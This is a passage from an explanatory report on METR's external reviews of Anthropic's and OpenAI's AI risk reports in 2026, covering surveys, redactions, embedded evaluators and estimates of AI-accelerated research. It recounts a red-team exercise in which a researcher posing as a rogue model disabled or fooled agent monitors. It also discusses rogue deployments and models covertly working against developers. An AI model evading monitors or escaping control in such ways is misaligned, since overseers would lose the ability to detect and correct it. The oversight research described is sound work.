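Anthropic had published the first answers in the system card for Opus 4.6. But people who read only the risk report saw a unanimous result, and METR wrote that the report's wording "somewhat overstates the results".

Anthropic had messaged the five employees directly to clarify what they meant. It said that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This is plausible, because the question was complicated. But Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, they had no chance to correct it, so the follow-up could have biased the result even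 if every correction was honest.

In March, METR was very uncertain how much pressure the five had felt to change their minds. It later saw summaries of the follow-up conversations, but not the conversations themselves, and found no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

During METR's next review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. The company had counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". Despite its private access, METR had accepted the wrong count and stated in its March review that all five changed their answers. It could correct this only after Anthropic shared more about the survey.

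The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. Anthropic would have got the same unanimous result if every employee had put the chance at 30%, which is far too high to rule the capability out.

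The survey's presentation may also have nudged employees towards reassuring answers. Its title named ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The question was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding and tools, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it reported the result. This made the result sound stronger, because an employee who doubted that modest improvements would be enough might still have expected larger ones to work.

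Sixteen people is also a small sample. If 17% of all technical staff believed the answer was "yes", a random sample of 16 who answered sincerely would still all say "no" about one time in 20. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but not errors that most employees share. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical of people's guesses about how far a model they had barely used could be improved.

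### Automated research, May 2026

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". On March 6, METR began reviewing the section on that risk. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI progress was speeding up, and an internal critique of the section.

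METR (2026) published its finding in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The report's main evidence was a survey, so METR's doubts about the survey weakened the whole case. METR also found gaps in the reasoning that even a perfect survey would not have filled.

Anthropic argued that if Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher, it cannot fully automate AI research, and therefore probably cannot automate research in other dangerous fields either. It further argued that if the model cannot fully automate research in any of these fields, the risk is low.

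The first step is sound within its limits, since entry-level work is part of the job. For the second, Anthropic wrote that it understood AI research better than any other field and used it as an "early proxy" for the others. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence on how soon AI might automate different sciences.

METR's objection to the last step was more serious. Even if people still chose the direction of research, models that wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results could speed up progress enough to cause the harms Anthropic had described. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about whether ruling out full automation was enough to show that the risk was low.

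Anthropic privately gave METR an analysis of how employees used the model, results on an index of AI capabilities, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this information made the risk look meaningfully lower. Some of the material Anthropic left out of that section of its risk report would therefore have helped its case, whereas critics of safety reports often suspect companies of holding back bad news.

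Even with the private material, METR needed other evidence before it could agree that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had used only the evidence in the original report. It would also have asked for much more information, and would have labelled some of the issues "critical" if Anthropic had not provided enough.

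METR again published two reviews, but it wrote the second before Anthropic had changed the public report. It expected the company to make clear that one employee had never directly answered the question, and to restore the word "modest". METR therefore removed one significant and one minor issue, and had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence. It still found the evidence inadequate, since the corrections would make the report more accurate without strengthening the case for low risk.

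METR suggested that future surveys include an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a better description of how long each person had used the model. Instead of relying on opinions, Anthropic could track how quickly its algorithms were becoming more efficient and how much it was spending on different parts of its research.

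The review did not cover the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. One contained the "very low" rating that Anthropic withdrew in August, after discovering that its filters had been off on its feedback platforms. METR's agreement about automated research was therefore not evidence that the report's other ratings were sound.

### Anthropic's power to block a review

METR did all this work under non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic could read each review before publication. In October 2025, Anthropic made no changes. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information and would not decide which conclusions METR could publish.

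For the reviews of March and May 2026, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR explained that the two organisations were still piloting the process, and that it wanted future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review. Anthropic made little use of its editing power. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and the May review had no redactions.

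Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This made it harder for Anthropic to use its veto quietly, because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. The May review is also good evidence that Anthropic would tolerate serious criticism, since it let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's report did not support its own conclusion.

But METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating in all three published reviews. The veto would matter most if METR concluded that a risk was high and wanted to publish that while the model was on sale, and nobody has seen how Anthropic would use it then.

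### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

METR's agreement is some evidence that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not show that Anthropic can reliably tell whether a model is dangerous. METR's opinion of the risk may be enough for someone deciding whether to worry about that one model. A regulator deciding whether to trust the company's next report should care more about METR's opinion of Anthropic's argument, because the company may use similar methods on a more capable model.

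The outside evidence that reassured METR, months of uneventful public use, will not always be available. It exists only after a company has released a model, so it cannot inform the decision to release, and a model that stays inside the company never produces it. Public use is also better evidence for some claims than for others. Some of Opus 4.6's many users would probably have noticed if it could automate AI research, but they would be much less likely to notice if a model had bad goals and seldom acted on them.

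In the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic called its argument that the model fell short of the threshold for stricter safeguards "more tenuous than for any previous model". It wrote that it was in a "gray zone", and that near-future models could, with high probability, cross the threshold. By the time METR published its May review, Anthropic had issued a system card for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Neither the February report's conclusion about automated research nor METR's agreement with it applied to that model.

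## Evaluators inside the companies, February to November 2026

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it criticised a case the company had written. In February 2026 it began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to make its own assessment of whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

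METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. For the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR combined this with test results, public documents and incidents the companies had reported to it privately. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down.

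METR assessed each company's internal use of AI rather than a single model before its release, and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had deep enough access to set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that its previous projects had needed. In 2024, it could not set an upper bound on what o1-preview could do.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. The report did not need their approval. By contrast, METR had needed OpenAI's approval for its posts in 2025, and Anthropic could veto METR's reviews that spring.

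### Three weeks as a rogue model

Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks working inside Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately from the pilot. The researcher played a misbehaving AI model and attacked some of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its agents.

METR reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had. The most advanced models had to work through hard tasks in written reasoning, which a monitor can read. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

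This kind of work can uncover problems that a review of documents would miss. A company can accurately report that it monitors its agents, but someone has to attack the monitors to find out how well they work. In October 2026 METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

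### How a silent exit can mislead readers

METR described the weaknesses of the four-company pilot in its report and wrote that it was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.

This could mislead readers. Suppose 100 companies take part over many rounds, and METR's private reports reveal a serious problem at 20 of them. Fifteen of those 20 leave. Eight of the other 80 also leave, for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of staff time. The public reports then cover 77 companies, and only five of these, or about 6%, have a serious problem, compared with 20% of the original group. Even if every report were accurate, readers would think serious problems were about a third as common as they are.

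If METR named the companies that left, readers would learn something from each departure, since 15 of the 23 departures in this example (about 65%) would involve a serious problem. Naming them would give companies a reason to stay, but cautious ones might refuse to join. METR wrote that it offered the silent exit partly because it needed good working relationships with companies.

The four companies in the report may be the only ones that ever took part. But because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell whether an absent company such as xAI left, declined to join, or was never invited.

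Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. METR also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers could therefore learn much more about the risk at leading companies in general than about which company was the most careless.

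METR sometimes withheld an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It gave this as an example of how its relationships with companies had affected its judgement. Omitting a claim one cannot defend is good practice, but if METR dropped weak criticism more readily than weak praise, the report would make the companies look slightly better than the evidence warranted. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

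A commenter on METR's summary thought the problem went beyond this pilot: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

### Anthropic's promise and its October terms

The case for putting evaluators inside companies permanently grew stronger that summer, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo had an interest in making this case because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but METR's work at Anthropic supports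 its argument about procedures.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei wrote that the evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and named METR as an example of a suitable team. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

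Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators would examine information the company could not publish, then share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic wanted the evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) described this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This went much further than the October 2025 arrangement, in which METR sent the company written questions and interviewed one employee.

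Anthropic also gave up its veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It kept the right to require redactions in narrow categories it had defined in advance. According to Сизов, these included customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. METR could describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thought they were justified, as long as it did not reveal what Anthropic had removed.

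METR had set out its own approach to risk assessment the day before. It later explained that these principles gave it the right to disclose whether a company had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. The unmarked redactions in the spring pilot would not meet this standard, because readers could not tell how many there were.

The new terms did not apply to work already under way. On October 20, five days after the announcement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) still followed the old terms. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could redact any part of their review or block it completely. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

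METR published its first assessment under the new terms on November 5. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR responded with a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

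Anthropic's redaction categories may well leave most of its files untouched, but even a narrow category can cover most of the evidence for a particular conclusion. METR was assessing how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, and the best evidence on that is likely to be information a competitor would want. An assessment of the company's biological safeguards might lose much less to this kind of redaction, although it would raise more concerns about misuse.

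### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had responded to Amodei on September 12 with his own pledge of employee-like access. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot. Two were new to this kind of arrangement with OpenAI: Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

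| Assessor | Subject | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a separate study of monitoring planned |
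| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

The assessors were to see material that outsiders rarely get, including unreleased models, training records and raw reasoning. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use" in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and it approves the staff Transluce sends.

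Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of organisations and its decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling a voluntary accord with the White House and had not mentioned the pledge. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since its main audience was OpenAI's own staff.

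OpenAI's terms may differ most from Anthropic's in how assessors can talk to employees. OpenAI approves a list of people whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx valued interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing."

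Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule helps guard against employees' mistakes, and a formal statement makes the company responsible if the information turns out to be false. But an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence may stay quiet if the assessor has to take the matter to management. At Anthropic in 2025, METR could contact employees privately.

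OpenAI told NPR that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. OpenAI also has a security reason to be careful. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator with deep access to two competing companies would be a much more attractive target.

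OpenAI's limits on publication are harder to defend. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, a much broader category than those Anthropic defined. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models. Outside testing before release doesn't cover these models, and they were central to Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, so an alarming result would at least reach people who oversee the company.

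Transluce can report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls a similar right an essential part of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI may redact evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers still don't see the missing evidence, but these rights keep them from mistaking an assessor's silence for reassurance. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

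### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

Gyges published the most forceful criticism of Amodei's plan in mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms. Gyges argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that the company could withdraw at any time.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest. The accountant's managers should not have that kind of history with the client's managers either. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw from any assessment of Anthropic by this standard.

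There are also indirect financial ties. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges acknowledged that METR had mostly cut this tie, but noted that it had recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving funds. Gyges suspected that the money had been meant for METR from the start, but could not prove it.

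METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges estimated that these were worth millions of dollars. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands of employees and millions of users. Gyges thought that even a completely independent METR could not record everything Anthropic was doing, let alone restrain it.

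Gyges also rejected the comparison with banks, because a bank supervisor works for the government and a bank cannot opt out of supervision. METR's staff would know that Anthropic could remove them if they caused trouble. Gyges thought Anthropic should instead have signed a legal agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable powers of oversight. METR could settle the question of conflicts of interest by hiring an accounting firm to examine its ties and publish the results.

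METR's published rules address part of this criticism. METR relies mainly on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, so it could probably survive the loss of any one funder.

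But the donation rule covers employees of AI companies, and Gyges' complaint was about investors. An evaluator has to use a company's model to test it, so free tokens for testing are closer to an auditor's access to the accounts than to a fee. However, METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and a company could take that benefit away.

Anthropic responds to the charge of dependence by saying that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR could meet that standard and still find it awkward to criticise friends. Its conduct is better evidence, because it has published two findings that an evaluator wanting only to please Anthropic would not have published. In May it wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks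 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

Even if everyone behaves well, six people can examine only a few questions closely. They will have to leave most of the company unexamined and rely on its employees to tell them where to look. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. This adds people and makes the company less reliant on METR's judgement, although Anthropic still chooses all the evaluators.

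Anthropic can also still end the arrangement. Because it announced the arrangement publicly, expelling the team would be much more noticeable than a silent exit from the spring pilot, and Anthropic would have to explain the decision. Outsiders would be less likely to notice if the team stayed but employees gradually became less willing to talk. METR would have to report that change, which could harm its relationship with the company.

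Some of the doubts would apply to any evaluator. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned against talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while the science was so young. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

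Unlike financial auditors, who check a company's accounts against existing rules, AI evaluators often have to decide what counts as good evidence while looking at it. Two competent teams with the same access could therefore reach different conclusions, which makes it more important for other researchers to see the evidence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's October terms that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other researchers cannot repeat an assessment if the company has redacted most of the relevant evidence.

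## One conclusion in a public and a private version, August to November 2026

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less firm in the private version, which METR read. It put its central estimate just under 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that the private report's figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa (2026) compared the two wordings in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a few days after METR published its findings in November.

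Outsiders can rarely compare public and private versions of a conclusion this directly. Anthropic wrote both versions for the same report, about the same models and from the same evidence, so new results cannot explain the difference.

Readers of the public version had some clues that the pace was rising. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems. A LessWrong essay, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, pointed out that one section of the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, although Anthropic concluded that the pace had not doubled. But faster-than-linear growth could mean a pace 1.3 times the old one or 1.9 times, and the published sentence gave readers no reason to prefer the higher figure.

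### The early warning threshold

The factor of 2 comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the test in the version of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic counts its progress as "dramatically accelerated" by AI if it observes or expects overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

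METR calls this an early warning threshold. A company that improves its models twice as fast has about half as long to study each new level of ability before the next one arrives, and the better models can speed up the research again. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, so a company can cross the threshold while the risk of a catastrophe is still low. In its verdict on the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

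Anthropic had also promised an outside review if the threshold was crossed and the report was significantly redacted. METR reviewed the August report anyway, but METR's findings on automated research came out about twelve weeks after the report.

Anthropic described the pace differently in two later documents, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and the S-1 it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) recalled an estimate from the system card in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Cotra quoted the S-1.

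| Date in 2026 | Document | Pace of research or progress |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just under 2, more likely too high than too low; above 2 "plausible" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| October | S-1, as Cotra quoted it in early November | "May imminently meet" the threshold |

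"At least 1.5" could mean 1.6 or 3, so readers could learn little from it about the threshold. The S-1 came much closer to expressing the doubts in the private report. Anthropic may have warned investors more carefully than it warned readers of the risk report because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The pace may also have risen in the months between the two documents.

### How METR measured the pace

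METR did its own independent analysis rather than simply repeating the numbers in the private report, but most of its data came from Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them scores for unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

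Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary left out the type of task and the wide range.

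The main benchmark evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explained that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

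The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. If the hardest tasks are much further apart in difficulty than the easy ones, solving a few more hard tasks represents more progress than solving the same number of easy ones. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The best models already solve most of the tasks, so their scores have little room to rise.

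When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the Anthropic-only figure could better reflect the company's pace.

With public models alone, as Mowshowitz acknowledged, a reader could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. An outsider with only public scores could therefore have accepted Anthropic's August sentence without making a mistake. The newer, unreleased models make a single jump less likely and a sustained acceleration more plausible. One of them may be the model Anthropic calls "Model 2", which Axios described in August as apparently more powerful than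 Mythos, and which the company did not plan to release.

METR's comparison period also differed slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much. METR warned that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly for part of that period. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above the average, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 would be about 1.6 by the policy's measure. But AI tools may already have helped researchers somewhat in 2024 and 2025, in which case the pace without AI was slower than the average and the true acceleration is larger.

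### How much of it was due to AI

Anthropic would not meet its threshold if it had doubled its pace only by hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it was much less sure what did. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

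If the pace had doubled, AI would then have supplied 80% of the increase, enough on its own to raise the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. So Anthropic could have been progressing twice as fast without AI alone having doubled its pace. The policy requires only that AI is plausibly the cause of the doubling, and does not clearly say how to treat a case in which AI caused most of it.

Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

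In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Like the fourfold gain in Anthropic's April survey, the figure describes individual speed, which is a poor measure of the company's progress. Someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

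METR also found that the models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" that this might come soon. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so it does not seem to have been seeking a dramatic result. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

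As part of the project, METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The estimate of the pace did not depend on it, but claims about safety spending are among the few safety claims that an outsider with access to a company's accounts could check with simple arithmetic.

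### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could list the kinds of information it had seen, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

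Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was making the research faster, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

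This is a good reason to hide a list of the methods that had worked best. Competitors who read it could avoid months of failed experiments, and a faster race would worsen the danger that the threshold is meant to signal. It's a weaker reason to hide rough totals or the size of a bottleneck, because competitors would learn much less from them about what to do. Outsiders cannot judge how much of each kind of material is missing.

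The evidence was also hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. If the hidden data had clearly supported one number, METR could have reported it and readers would have lost little. METR's own team was not unanimous, and another competent team might have reached a different answer because combining the data took judgement.

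METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its complaint may understate its objections. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, especially of the analysis of bottlenecks, but thought the report was worth having despite them. He urged the US Congress to subpoena the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had proposed. In Britain, a parliamentary committee asked for the full text in a letter dated November 27.

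### False, selective or defensible?

Nobody has shown that Anthropic's August sentence was false. It would be false if AI had been speeding up Anthropic's research by more than a factor of 2 in July, which METR called plausible but not established. METR's benchmark estimate, made three months later with newer models, was 1.9. Cotra went further and concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. Her judgement also concerns early November, so she could be right even if the August sentence was true when Anthropic published it.

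Anthropic can defend the sentence on several grounds. Its best estimate was below 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The sentence was about the speedup caused by AI, and METR later guessed that AI alone accounted for a factor of about 1.8. Some reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give much lower figures. In the same public report, Anthropic admitted that it had become less confident in its assessment and that its tests were becoming less useful. It also gave METR the private text and let METR publish the passage that made the public version look bad, although Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's review.

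But the sentence didn't tell readers that the estimate was very close to 2, which was what they most needed to know. If the central estimate was 1.95 and the uncertainty was about as wide as in METR's benchmark analysis, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be a little over 40%. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but the company still called a figure above 2 plausible. "Not yet by a factor of 2" suggests much more certainty than that. METR thought that describing the result as roughly 2 would have told readers more than describing it as less than 2.

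Secrecy is not a convincing excuse for the omission. Anthropic could have added "though we may already have exceeded it" without revealing how it trains its models or any other technical detail, and in November it allowed METR to print that the company might have exceeded a factor of 2. The addition would also have taken up almost no space in a 186-page report.

On this evidence the wording was selective, and it favoured Anthropic by placing the company clearly on the side of the threshold where it had fewer obligations. That doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. People who have to answer yes or no on whether a threshold has been crossed will naturally give the more likely answer. This is risky with an early warning threshold, because a company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not will often give the warning late. Anthropic has been more cautious about biological weapons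 since 2025, and has applied stronger safeguards where it could not rule out the danger.

The omission probably did limited harm. Dario Amodei warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and called for the industry to slow down, so the public knew Anthropic was worried before it got the number from METR. In August thezvi had called the risk report a moderately positive surprise, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The omitted information was material to one of the report's main conclusions, though it was not the worst of it.

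METR only had to read the private report to discover that its wording differed from the public version, which did not require the eleven weeks of access it needed to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing. A short review of the full text by any competent outsider before publication could have caught the discrepancy.

### The misalignment section

On October 20, METR published a short review of roughly this kind, covering another part of the August report, the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology in response to Anthropic's comments.

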